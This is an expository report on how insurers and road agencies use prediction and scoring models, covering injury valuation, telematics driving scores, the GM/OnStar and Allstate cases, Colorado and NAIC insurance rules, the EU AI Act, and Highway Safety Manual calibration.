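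The best-known dispute over automated injury valuation concerns Colossus, a program that American insurers have used for decades. An adjuster enters the diagnoses, treatment and lasting effects. The program converts these into severity points, then into a range of dollar amounts, at rates that each company sets from past settlements. In 2010, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to end an investigation by state regulators into its use of the program. The regulators criticised Allstate for setting the rates inconsistently across regions, but did not find a general practice of underpayment.

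Converting points to dollars can undervalue an injury even if the points describe it perfectly. Suppose 100 similar injuries settled for an average of $20,000 and another five went to trial, where juries awarded an average of $200,000. The average over all 105 is about $28,600. A company that left out the trials would value the same injury 30% lower.

The value of a written-off car is easier to check, because similar cars are for sale, but owners can still find it hard to challenge valuations as a group. Simpson (2026), in *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey*, reports that a federal judge refused to let a class action proceed against GEICO for allegedly underpaying owners. The case concerned vehicle values, so it does not show whether software values injuries correctly.

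### Fault and fraud

Neither the cost of a claim nor the severity of an injury shows who caused the crash. A model might learn that the driver behind was at fault in 90% of past rear-end collisions, but that rate does not show whether the car in front reversed in a particular crash. Video, vehicle data and witness accounts can help establish that.

Companies usually know whether a claim was fraudulent only if somebody investigated it, so the data used to train fraud models reflect investigators' earlier suspicions. Fraud is also rare, so false alarms are common, as they are for severe crashes. If 2% of claims are fraudulent and a model flags 70% of those and 5% of the honest ones, 78% of the flagged claims will be honest. If unusual injuries raise the fraud score, some of those honest claims will come from badly hurt people waiting for money to pay for treatment.

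### How driving data become a score

Insurers traditionally price policies using age, address, type of car and past claims. Telematics adds data on how, when and where people drive. A phone can record its position, speed, direction and altitude every few seconds. Software divides this data into trips and counts events such as sudden braking. Analysts give each count a weight based on how often similar drivers later made claims.

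Here is a simple version with invented weights:

expected claims a year = 0.05 × exp[0.10 × (hard brakes per 100 miles − 2) + 0.02 × (% of miles late at night − 5)]

A driver with two hard brakes per 100 miles and 5% of miles late at night has the average expected number of claims, 0.05. A driver with five hard brakes per 100 miles and 10% of miles late at night has 0.05 × exp(0.4), or about 0.075. At $8,000 a claim, the expected cost is $400 for the first driver and $597 for the second. The company can then convert the result into a score from 0 to 100 or a price band.

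If a driver brakes hard twice per 100 miles and drives 5% of their miles late at night, but half of the miles their phone records are on a bus, their score will be wrong. With a bus that brakes hard eight times per 100 miles and makes 15% of its miles late at night, the combined record shows five hard brakes per 100 miles and 10% late-night miles. The phone has recorded every event correctly, but the passenger pays more because of the bus driver's braking. The insurer would need to identify who was driving before calculating the score.

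Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens (2018), in *Unravelling the Predictive Power of Telematics Data in Car Insurance Pricing*, studied young Belgian drivers whose cars had recording devices. Adding data on where, when and how far they drove improved predictions of claim frequency and made it unnecessary to know the driver's sex. Because the result concerns only the number of claims, it is not evidence that the data predict the cost of each claim or the injuries involved. Young people who bought that policy may also differ from other drivers, and the study did not test the commercial scores that American companies sell.

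A useful test of a commercial score would fix each driver's score on January 1 and count their claims over the following year. It would compare how well the score predicts those claims with how well the insurer's existing price and annual mileage predict them together, since people who drive further have more chances to crash. If the score predicts better than the existing price only because it includes mileage, that does not justify collecting every location and braking event.

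### The General Motors order

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors and OnStar of selling precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without properly informing drivers or getting their consent. It alleged that the company used a misleading process to enrol drivers in OnStar and a feature called Smart Driver. According to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*, General Motors allegedly sold records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to consumer reporting agencies, the kind of company that compiles credit reports, and insurers allegedly used the agencies' reports to set prices and refuse cover.

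The FTC finalised its settlement with General Motors on January 14, 2026. For five years, the company may not give drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. It must also give drivers more information and choice about how it uses their data. Drivers can still join an insurer's own telematics programme, and the order lets the company send locations to emergency services after a crash.

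The FTC's case was about deception and consent, and it did not establish whether the driving records predicted claims well. Even accurate predictions would not have been a defence to the charge that drivers never agreed to the sale of those records.

### The cases against Allstate and Arity

Texas sued six Allstate companies on January 13, 2025, including Arity, the group's driving-data business. White & Case's *Texas Attorney General's Landmark Privacy Lawsuit Signals New Era* reports that the state accuses them of secretly collecting data from 45 million Americans through software in other companies' phone apps and using it to score drivers for car insurance. Allstate denies wrongdoing. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data*, the company says Arity helps people get the most accurate price after they consent "in a simple and transparent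 way".

So far, the Texas case has been about where the state can sue. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reports that on April 10, 2025, a trial judge ruled that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over Allstate Corp. or Arity 875, one of the Arity companies. The state's appeal names only Arity 875. The appeal judges seemed divided at a hearing on May 21, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026), and there is no reported decision as of early December.

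It is unclear which other companies remain in the case. The law firm Daniel Stark says Allstate is still a defendant and is exchanging evidence with the state. This could be consistent with the April ruling, because Technology Law's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Takes Action Against Allstate* lists two other Allstate insurers among the six defendants.

Drivers have brought their own case, which combines 15 private lawsuits, in a federal court in Illinois. They say the software had no reliable way to tell whether the person carrying the phone was driving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Narrows Privacy Case Over Driver Data Collection* (2026). If they are right, the bus example above could describe real customers. According to Jonathan Stempel of Reuters, Allstate replied that the drivers never alleged that it had captured their own data or that their premiums had gone up.

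Judge Daniel dismissed some claims in March 2026 and let others continue. InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can't delete class action over alleged secret app tracking* reports that he found the complaint contained nothing about premiums before and after the alleged use of the data. He also ruled that drivers could not sue under state law where Allstate had to file its rates with a regulator, because that would challenge prices the regulator had already dealt with. Claims for damages set by statute survived because they do not require proof of a higher premium.

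This leaves regulators with much of the responsibility for checking prices. Drivers may win damages over how a company collected their data without any court examining whether the scores were accurate. The case has not reached a judgment on either question.

### Accurate prices and the objections to them

Insurers argue that accurate prices are fairer and reward careful driving. Suppose half of a company's customers are careful drivers with an expected cost of $300 each, and the other half have an expected cost of $500 each. If everyone pays $400, each careful driver subsidises another customer by $100. A rival that can identify the careful drivers will offer them $300, and the first company will then lose money on the customers who stay.

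Critics object that many of the inputs are proxies for circumstances drivers can't easily change. Late-night driving can reflect a hospital job, and hard braking can reflect living in a district with crowded streets. Critics say these drivers pay more because of such circumstances, while the discount supposedly rewards better driving. This objection doesn't depend on the score being wrong, since these drivers may really have more claims.

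Drivers are also less free to refuse than they seem if most careful drivers share their data. In the example, once all the $300 customers who are willing to share have left the common pool, its price rises towards $500. A careful driver who values privacy then pays up to $200 a year extra to keep their movements private. Companies could reduce this pressure by collecting less data, such as only annual mileage.

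People cannot easily contest a score without the records behind it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law that covers consumer reporting agencies, gives people the right to be told when an insurer charges them more because of an agency's report, and the right to dispute errors in that report. But someone who sees only a score of 61 cannot tell that the agency counted their bus journeys as driving. They need a list of trips and events, a way to mark the trips on which they were not driving, and a new price after the correction.

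### Testing a score for unfair discrimination

American insurance law has traditionally treated price differences as fair if they match differences in expected cost. Colorado's law, Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers’ use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), goes further, with a definition of unfair discrimination that departs from the historical one, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What Colorado's New Data Regulations Could Mean for Insurers, Agents* (2023). Under that definition, regulators look for a correlation between the data or model and a protected characteristic such as race, and then for a disproportionately negative outcome for the group. The outcome is unfair if it exceeds what the reasonable correlation with the insurance practice, including losses and costs, can explain.

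Suppose a driving score puts people into a high-risk band, with a price of $600 before expenses, or a low-risk band at $350. The insurer compares two racial groups of equal size:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share in high-risk band | 20% | 40% |
| Average price | $400 | $450 |
| Average claims cost | $400 | $410 |
| Claims cost per driver in high-risk band | $600 | $500 |
| Claims cost per driver in low-risk band | $350 | $350 |

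The score is correlated with race, because it puts twice as large a share of group B in the high-risk band. Group B's members pay $50 more on average, but their claims cost only $10 more, so claim costs don't explain $40 of the difference. The last two rows show that this excess comes from the high-risk band, where the score overestimates the risk of group B's drivers.

A traditional comparison of the two bands might not show that the extra charge for the high-risk band is right for group A but too high for group B. Across both groups, drivers in the high-risk band cost the insurer about $533 each and those in the low-risk band $350, which supports charging the high-risk band more. To find the overcharge, the insurer has to compare price and cost within each group. It could then remove inputs such as hard braking one at a time, refit the model and repeat the comparison on later claims.

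The $40 might also be due to chance. With the same variation in claims as in the pricing example, the insurer would need about 56,000 policies from group B, each observed for a year, to estimate their average cost to within $40. Insurers seldom record race, so they may have to estimate it from surnames and addresses. If 20% of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, the $50 difference in price will appear to be only $30, so a small measured gap is weak evidence that a score is fair.

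### Colorado's rules for car insurers

In October 2025, Colorado extended its life insurance governance rules to car and health insurance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers external data, such as credit scores, location, court records and telematics, and models that use such data. Insurers must have a system for checking whether the data or models lead to unfair racial discrimination, and must correct any discrimination that the required tests detect.

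The board or one of its committees must oversee this system. The insurer must keep an inventory of its models with version numbers and monitor whether their performance changes, and it remains responsible when a vendor supplies the data or software. It must also give complainants enough information to take "meaningful action" against an adverse decision. Since July 1, 2026, car insurers have had to show the regulator all these records on request and file an annual report in which an officer attests to compliance.

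The regulation leaves the quantitative tests to separate requirements. In September 2025, Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) still advised companies to watch for guidance on these tests. Until a regulator sets the method and the size of an acceptable gap, two insurers could test the same score and reach different conclusions.

The rules also make a doctor or other provider ultimately responsible when a model informs a health insurer's refusal to authorise care, but they don't require anyone with medical training to take responsibility when a car insurer's model classes an injury as minor. A triage model that uses only the company's own claim files may fall outside the regulation, which is triggered mainly by the use of external data.

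### The national bulletin and evaluation tool

Most other states rely on broader guidance. In 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI systems, controlling their risks and overseeing vendors, and existing laws on unfair pricing and claims handling still apply. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that about half of the states had adopted the bulletin in full or in part by April 2026.

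The association has also developed a set of questions that regulators can use in examinations, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contains the fifth draft and a plan to consider a final version for adoption in November. The questions cover how many models affect consumers, which ones are high-risk, what data they use and how the company tested them. The draft lists pricing, claims and fraud separately, so an examiner can see whether a company has only one test for all three.

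The draft includes questions about each high-risk model's purpose, its limitations, the date of its last test and the methods used to check accuracy, discrimination and changes in performance. An examiner could use the answers to find out that a company had started using an injury model to predict costs. But insurers set their own criteria for "high-risk", and states can choose whether to use the questions. Regulators will also keep the answers confidential, so an injured person may never learn that an examiner found a fault in the model used to value their claim.

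Hilton (2025) reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the project. A life insurers' association asked regulators to leave out algorithms that do not make decisions on their own. The NAIC working group refused, because such systems still influence human decisions. This matters for injury claims, where an adjuster may make the formal decision but start from the software's figure.

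Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told the regulators that, when asked about governance, insurers most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. He had seen little documentation of this and suggested asking insurers for an example in which a person had challenged or changed a result. For injury claims, a regulator could also ask how often adjusters raise or lower the software's valuation, and whether the software's figure or the adjuster's was closer to the injured person's eventual losses.

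### European law

The EU's AI Act lists risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk uses of AI. The list does not name motor insurance, so using a driving score to price car insurance would not fall under that entry, although using the same score to price life insurance would. The entry also does not mention claims handling, so it does not cover a model that values injury claims after a crash.

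Motor insurers are still subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another company relies on it heavily. A firm that sells driving scores to insurers could face the same argument.

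European equality law can also prohibit accurate pricing. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the same court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices when statistics supported it. The ban took effect in December 2012, even though young men have more serious crashes than young women. An insurer can still charge a young man more for driving fast at night, as long as it would charge a young woman the same for the same driving.

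## Engineering standards, AI laws and management standards

Colorado requires car insurers to show that their models do not discriminate by race, but no comparable American rule specifies how a road agency should test a model that ranks its junctions. The agency can use an engineering manual, some research guides and several voluntary standards. European law imposes more requirements, mainly on models that help to dispatch ambulances.

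### Calibrating the manual's equations

The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published the first edition of the Highway Safety Manual in 2010. AASHTO describes the manual as guidance, so it binds an agency only if a law, a contract or the agency's own rules adopt it.

Under the manual, the main evidence is a comparison of its equations' predictions with local crash counts. Crash levels differ between states because of climate, drivers, animals on the road and crash-reporting rules. *Appendix to HSM Part C* (2009), a late draft of the first edition, describes how to correct for these differences. The agency chooses a type of road or junction and selects 30 to 50 sites of that type, preferably at random, that together have at least 100 crashes a year. It then collects one to three full years of crash counts, plus the traffic volumes and road features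 used in the equation.

It then runs the unadjusted equation on every site. For a rural four-legged junction with signals, the equation is:

Predicted crashes = exp[−5.73 + 0.60 × ln(major-road traffic) + 0.20 × ln(minor-road traffic)]

With 10,000 vehicles a day on the major road and 2,000 on the minor one, this gives 3.73 crashes a year. A left-turn lane on one approach multiplies that by 0.82, which lowers it to 3.06. The agency adds up the predictions for all the sites and divides:

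calibration factor = observed crashes / predicted crashes

In an FHWA example, an agency borrows a crash model for road corridors and uses the Minnesota version because its own roads most resemble that state's. The model predicts 360.25 crashes on ten corridors over three years, and 328 occurred. The factor is 328 / 360.25 = 0.910, so a corridor with a raw prediction of 40 crashes gets 36.4. By the same arithmetic, the 25 to 80% overestimates in Oregon correspond to factors between 0.80 and 0.56.

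The factor's difference from 1 could be due to chance. A count of 328 has a standard deviation of at least √328, or about 18, which gives the factor a 95% interval from roughly 0.81 to 1.01. With the manual's minimum of 100 crashes in a single year, the interval would extend about 20% either side of the factor. This uncertainty is one reason to use two or three years of data, although the appendix advises against using more than three because crash levels change over time. It recommends calculating a new factor at least every two to three years.

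Agencies must not use crash records to choose calibration sites. In the simulation by Srinivasan and colleagues, an agency that calibrated on the 50 worst sites would have overestimated crashes at those sites over the next five years by 43%.

### What a calibration factor leaves untested

A single factor changes the forecast for every site of one type by the same percentage, so it can change how those sites rank against other types, which have their own factors, but not how they rank against each other. It can also hide large errors. Suppose an equation predicts 100 crashes at busy junctions, which had 140, and 100 at quiet junctions, which had 60. The factor is 200 / 200 = 1.00, although the forecast was 29% too low for the busy junctions and 67% too high for the quiet ones.

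A bigger gap is that the factor doesn't test severity predictions, because the appendix tells agencies to count crashes of every severity when they calculate it. If an equation correctly predicts 200 crashes and a default table classes 3% of them as fatal or serious (KA), the forecast is six KA crashes. The factor would still be 1.00 if there were actually 12. The manual encourages agencies to replace some of its default proportions with local ones, and an agency could also calculate a separate factor for KA crashes. But if 3% of crashes are KA, it would need about 3,300 crashes to get 100 KA crashes.

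Reporting rules affect the factor too. If a state stops recording crashes with less than $3,000 of damage, the observed total falls and so does the factor, even though just as many people are hurt. Missing road data have a similar effect. An agency that has not counted the driveways along its rural two-lane roads may assume five per mile for calibration. If there are really 15, the resulting error becomes part of the factor, and nobody can tell from the factor that the assumption was wrong.

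The procedure sets no limit on the factor beyond which an agency must reject the equation, and a factor of 2.5 corrects the total just as 0.91 does. An agency could calculate the same ratio for a random forest, but it would still need to run the tests described earlier on later years and on the worst sites. The appendix also says that equations fitted to an agency's own data may be more reliable than borrowed ones, and encourages agencies with the skills to develop them.

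### The second edition

The second edition adds six chapters, which cover pedestrians and cyclists, predictions for whole areas, the systemic approach (treating a type of site wherever it occurs), general concepts of prediction, and choosing and applying crash modification factors. None of them is about machine learning. The manual will no longer print its own list of approved crash modification factors, and it will rename the multipliers in its prediction equations "adjustment factors".

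The main change for severity is a set of new equations. According to the National Academies, rural multilane highways get separate equations for crashes with any injury, crashes with at least a suspected minor injury, and damage-only crashes. For rural two-lane roads, the manual still uses a table of proportions to divide crashes among the individual severity levels. If the table puts 3% of crashes in the severe group, a straight road and a winding one with the same predicted total get the same predicted number of severe crashes. For roundabouts, the manual instead uses severity distribution functions, which are equations that divide injury crashes among the levels.

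The drafting team compared the new equations for consistency and credibility, and adjusted many of them to data from one state. The adjustment makes the equations easier to compare, but an agency elsewhere still has to calibrate them to its own crashes.

FHWA found that the first edition's severity function for freeways predicted more fatal and serious crashes where the shoulder had rumble strips, although current evidence is that the strips reduce crashes. FHWA has not yet found the reason, so the team removed the adjustment for rumble strips. The team also left out models of vehicles running off the road, partly because they predicted too many such crashes compared with past records. These decisions were sensible, but they relied on judgment about whether results looked right, and errors would be harder to catch where nobody knew what result to expect.

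The revised chapter on evaluating safety measures has more on how to develop crash modification factors but no longer covers experimental design. That is a pity, because choosing sites at random could avoid a lot of bias.

AASHTO first planned to publish the second edition in 2025. FHWA's *HSM Implementation Pooled Fund Study* (2025) reported that autumn that members had finished voting on it and that publication was expected in spring 2026. But in FHWA's *HSM Implementation Pooled Fund Study* (2026), which covers April to June, a contractor preparing a guide to the new edition had just received permission to use a "working draft". Caltrans' *Highway Safety Manual 2nd Edition (HSM2) Implementation* (2026), from May, also treats the edition as unpublished. There is no sign that it has appeared since, so the first edition still seems to be current in early December 2026.

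FHWA expects states to need time after the second edition of the Highway Safety Manual (HSM) is published to calibrate the new models and vet them for their own use. FHWA stopped developing its free crash-prediction software in 2021, and parts of that software will become obsolete because the new models for pedestrians and cyclists have a different form. During the transition, two consultants could give an agency different forecasts for the same junction only because they used different editions. Agencies can set their own rules for the transition. TxDOT's *HSM 2nd Edition*, a page in the Texas transport department's manual, makes users responsible for adopting relevant material once the edition is public.

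### Research guides and road-safety law

The National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), which state transport departments fund, publishes advice on newer methods. Its Report 1122 is a guide to machine learning for these departments, and Report 1152 is also advisory. Neither can require a department to test a severity model or stop it from using a bad one. A department can make specific tests from such advice legally binding by including them in a contract, and the vendor would then have to provide the results.

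Federal rules for the Highway Safety Improvement Program bind the states, but they mostly cover data and process. States must use safety data to choose projects and must evaluate the results. The rules also set September 30, 2026, as the deadline for states to have access to a basic set of road and traffic data for all public roads. Better traffic data would help with the calibration described above, but the rules do not set a minimum accuracy for models that use this data.

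The EU's 2008 directive on road infrastructure safety management, substantially amended in 2019, binds member states. It covers the trans-European network, motorways and other primary roads, so most city junctions fall outside it. Governments had to assess the safety of the whole covered network by 2024 and must reassess it at least every five years. They must evaluate the risk of crashes and how severe the impacts would be, and put every section into one of at least three safety classes.

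The directive bases the assessment primarily on a visual examination of the road's design, on site or by electronic means. Assessors also analyse sections that have been open for more than three years and have had many serious crashes relative to their traffic. A model could help with either task, for example by finding unprotected trees in road images or by estimating crash severity. But the directive includes no test of how well the model does this, and a country could meet its duty to classify every section even if its classifications predict later injuries poorly.

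### The AI Act's test for road traffic

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk, and providers have to show that their high-risk systems meet them. A system can be classed as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposes a narrow reading of the road-traffic entry, under which a safety component must itself help to keep the infrastructure physically intact by averting or limiting dangers that could injure people or damage property. Systems that only inform, organise or optimise do not count. The road authority or other operator using the system must also be a "critical entity", formally identified as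 such by its government under a separate EU law on the resilience of essential services.

In the Commission's examples, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights accordingly is high-risk. An analytics platform that studies live traffic data but does not directly trigger changes in traffic management is not high-risk, because traffic systems can work without it. The table applies the same reasoning to crash predictions. Its first two classifications are the Commission's, and the others are inferences from the draft and the Act.

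| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights adjusted by AI | Yes, if a critical entity uses them | Acts directly on traffic |
| Traffic analytics platform | No | Gives information only |
| Model that ranks junctions for rebuilding | Probably not | Informs a spending decision made months later |
| Crash forecast that automatically lowers speed limits | Probably, if a critical entity uses it | Acts on traffic much as the lights do |
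| The same forecast on an operator's screen | Probably not | Resembles the analytics platform |
| AI model that decides which ambulance goes first | Yes | Falls under a separate entry for emergency dispatch |

The negative answer is least certain for the ranking model. The draft's safety functions include detecting a need for maintenance or inspections whose omission could directly endanger the infrastructure and people, and engineers also use a ranking to decide where to inspect. But they inspect these junctions to find a better layout, such as one with a left-turn lane, rather than to check for wear. Colorado's Supreme Court drew a similar line between repairing a road and upgrading it. The Commission also excludes a predictive-maintenance system that is only one precaution among several, and engineers normally follow a junction ranking with site visits and their own judgment.

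The road-traffic examples do not fit the proposed test very well. A car can hit a pedestrian without damaging the road, so a test based on the physical integrity of infrastructure omits much of road safety. The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. A road authority might argue that this exclusion covers crashes caused by drivers, although adaptive traffic lights are meant to prevent such crashes. Yet the high-risk examples include a real-time translation tool that helps control-centre staff talk to drivers, so a supplier of crash warnings cannot be confident that its own product is not a safety component.

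Under the draft, AI components that jointly have a material influence on an individual decision count as one system. The crash forecast and the software that changes the speed limit would therefore need to be assessed together, and a provider couldn't avoid the high-risk class by separating them.

Because of the critical-entity condition, the same traffic-light software could be high-risk in one city and not in another. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that a system is outside this entry if the organisation deploying it has not been designated a critical entity. Operators need not tell suppliers that they are critical entities, and the European Commission suggests that they can instead require compliance when they buy a system. This protects sensitive information, but outsiders may be unable to find out which rules apply to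 their local traffic lights.

### Ambulance dispatch under the Act

A separate entry in Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. A model that estimates injury severity to help a dispatcher decide which ambulance goes first fits this description. The critical-entity condition in the infrastructure entry does not apply here.

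The model remains high-risk even if the dispatcher can overrule it. The European Commission treats human involvement as one of the duties for high-risk systems, and a provider cannot avoid the classification by having a person approve each result. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Software that formats a caller's address might qualify, but a severity estimate that changes the order in which dispatchers send ambulances would be hard to describe as such a task.

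In a service like OnStar's, a private call centre calculates the risk and the public emergency service decides what to send. If the two arrangements together materially influence the dispatch, the rule on combined systems suggests that the Act should still apply even though the work is split between organisations. A provider might still argue that its alert is only one of many pieces of information, particularly where the emergency service has no rule for using it.

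Whether the Act applies may also depend on the type of model. In February 2025, the Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system, and they exclude some uses of well-established methods such as logistic regression. OnStar's second model was a logistic regression whose weights anyone could put into a spreadsheet. If a European service used such a model, its provider could argue that the Act did not apply, while a random forest with the same inputs and worse predictions would be covered. The distinction makes little sense for an injured person, and a court might not accept the provider's argument.

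The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, use sufficiently representative data, and keep technical documentation. They must test the system against measures and thresholds that they set in advance to suit its purpose. The instructions for users must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. For a severity model, these duties should produce evidence on recall, false alarms and the people in the training data. But the Act sets no numerical requirement for any of these, and it does not require providers to use hospital outcomes instead of police codes.

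The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A longer period may be appropriate for ambulance dispatch, because logs kept for only six months would be gone if a family asked a year later why help was slow. People significantly affected by certain decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. That right covers the dispatch entry but not the infrastructure entry, so the family of somebody killed at a badly ranked junction could not use it even if the ranking were classed as high-risk.

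### The status and dates of the rules

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on May 19, 2026, and the consultation ran until June 23. No final version seems to have been published as of early December, so the examples could still change. Even the final guidelines will only be the Commission's interpretation, which the EU's Court of Justice can disagree with.

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald, a system in use before the new date stays outside the requirements unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities' existing systems must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes.

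A public ambulance service that starts using a severity model in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, provided it does not significantly change the design before then. If it starts in January 2028, the rules apply from the first day. A private call centre that starts in November 2027 could keep the old design indefinitely without complying. Refitting the same equation to newer crashes may well not count as a significant design change, while replacing it with a language model probably would. The delay gives providers time to collect hospital outcomes, but it also gives buyers a reason to install untested systems just before the rules take effect.

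### Federal rules in the United States

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, binds federal agencies. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects in certain areas, including health, safety, civil rights and critical infrastructure. The classification depends on how the agency uses the output. A severity model would probably qualify if officials used its ranking to decide which federally owned roads to rebuild, but it would not if they used it to choose topics for a research conference.

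Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, under conditions that reflect the intended use, and complete an impact assessment covering each system's purpose, expected benefits, data quality and risks. They must also monitor the systems after deployment, train operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. The deadline for these practices was April 3, 2026. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of them, and limited pilots can be exempt.

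These demands are useful, but they leave the agency to decide what level of performance is sufficient. Miller, Datta and colleagues proposed software for reviewing truck crashes, and whether it counts as high-impact may depend on how it is used. If it only finds the relevant sentences in a police report, its output may not be a principal basis for deciding whether the crash was preventable. If it suggests a verdict that staff usually accept, the case for calling it high-impact is much stronger, because the verdict can affect a trucking company's safety record.

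The memorandum also required agencies to publish compliance plans. The US Department of Transportation's plan covers how the department governs its own AI. Neither document governs a state's choice of junctions or a county ambulance service's dispatch software. States and counties own most American roads, so neither document applies to most of the site-ranking models described here.

Two bills in Congress, H.R. 6874 and S. 3572, would fund predictive analytics for road safety. Neither imposes any duties unless it becomes law, and each will lapse if Congress has not passed it by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027. The funding could pay for better validation or only for more software. Congress could encourage validation by requiring recipients to have their models independently tested on later crashes.

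### Voluntary standards for management and reporting

Four voluntary instruments come up in discussions of AI or road safety, but they ask for different evidence:

| Instrument | Intended users | Evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 39001 (2012) | Organisations that affect road traffic | Safety objectives, monitoring of crashes and injuries, incident investigations, audits | Outside certifiers, if the organisation wants a certificate |
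| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | AI risk and impact assessments, records of data, testing and operation, audits | Outside certifiers, if the organisation wants a certificate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Any organisation that works with AI | Description of the use, measured risks, and decisions about them | The organisation itself, unless a customer or regulator asks |
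| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Researchers who publish medical prediction models | A 27-item account of data, methods and results | Journals, reviewers and readers |

ISO 39001 is the only one of the four written for road safety. An organisation that follows it monitors deaths and serious injuries, as well as factors that affect them, such as speed and seat-belt use. Those are the right outcomes to monitor, but a good result on these measures is not evidence that a severity model worked. A road agency could use a poor model and still see injuries fall because cars became safer.

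ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can check whether a company assessed the risks of a severity model, recorded where the data came from and tested the model before release. A company whose model finds only 30% of severe injuries could still earn a certificate if it had followed its procedures, documented the recall and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable for the intended use. A certificate therefore gives a buyer some assurance about the records, but the buyer still has to ask for the test results.

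The framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. For a dispatch model, mapping would include finding out what the dispatcher knows when a call comes in, and measuring would include testing the model with only that information. The framework fits this problem well, but it does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so two ambulance services could both follow it and accept very different miss rates.

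TRIPOD+AI comes from medicine and is the most specific about prediction. It applies to both regression and machine-learning models, which avoids the odd distinction between them that might arise under the AI Act. It does not bind crash researchers, but they could adopt most of it with few changes.

Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI state when each input was measured. In crash studies, this would expose inputs that leak the outcome, such as the number of violations. They also explain how they handled rare outcomes and whether they corrected the probabilities afterwards. Koohfar and Kumar would therefore have had to describe their artificial fatal crashes more fully, ideally stating whether they created them before or after splitting the data. Researchers following TRIPOD+AI also report how well a model separates cases and how well it is calibrated, though calibration measures are rare in crash-severity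 studies. They include confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, which would let readers see how imprecise a recall estimate based on nine severe injuries is.

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline and does not tell researchers which design to choose or what recall to reach, so a complete report can still describe a bad model. But complete reporting lets outsiders find the model's flaws. Crash journals could require a similar checklist now with little effort, although it would not affect a vendor that never publishes its tests.

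### Why vehicle standards do not fill the gap

Vendors sometimes cite car-industry standards, but these don't cover crash-severity prediction. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in the safety-related electrical and electronic systems of production road vehicles. An airbag controller, for example, could fail to fire the airbag in a crash or fire it when there is none. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often drivers face the situation and how easily they could control it, then apply stricter development methods to the worst hazards.

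A model that ranks junctions on an office computer is not part of a vehicle, and neither is a severity model on a call centre's server, even if its data come from a car whose electronics meet the standard. Meeting the standard may help ensure that the crash sensor works, but it does not ensure that the call centre's model converts the sensor's reading into the right probability.

The definition of failure also differs. OnStar's model assigned a risk of 0.5% to a driver who had been badly hurt by a falling object. Nothing malfunctioned, because the equation worked as designed with the data it had. A related standard, ISO 21448, does address hazards caused by an inadequate design in a system that works as designed. But it too is for functions of road vehicles, so it does not cover the analysis of crash records in an office.

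### No required minimum score

None of these instruments sets a minimum recall, precision or calibration for a crash-severity model. The nearest figure is the likelihood ratio of at least 2 in the American guideline for field triage. The guideline is advisory, and at the injury rate among OnStar's drivers, a model could meet that ratio even if only about 3% of its alerts were correct. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set thresholds, but each provider chooses its own.

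There are good reasons not to set one performance threshold for every use. A minimum recall alone would reward flagging every crash as severe, and a minimum precision would penalise models used where severe crashes are rare. For a ranking of junctions, recall depends on how many junctions the agency decides it can afford to treat.

Despite these objections, a regulator or buyer could set a different kind of minimum requirement, that a model must outperform the method it would replace. The comparison would use later cases that the developer had not seen, with the relative weight of misses and false alarms fixed beforehand. The commercial forecasts for Sunrise Boulevard in Florida, which did little better than random alarms, would probably have failed. The requirement would be the same everywhere, although the score needed to meet it would depend on the use.

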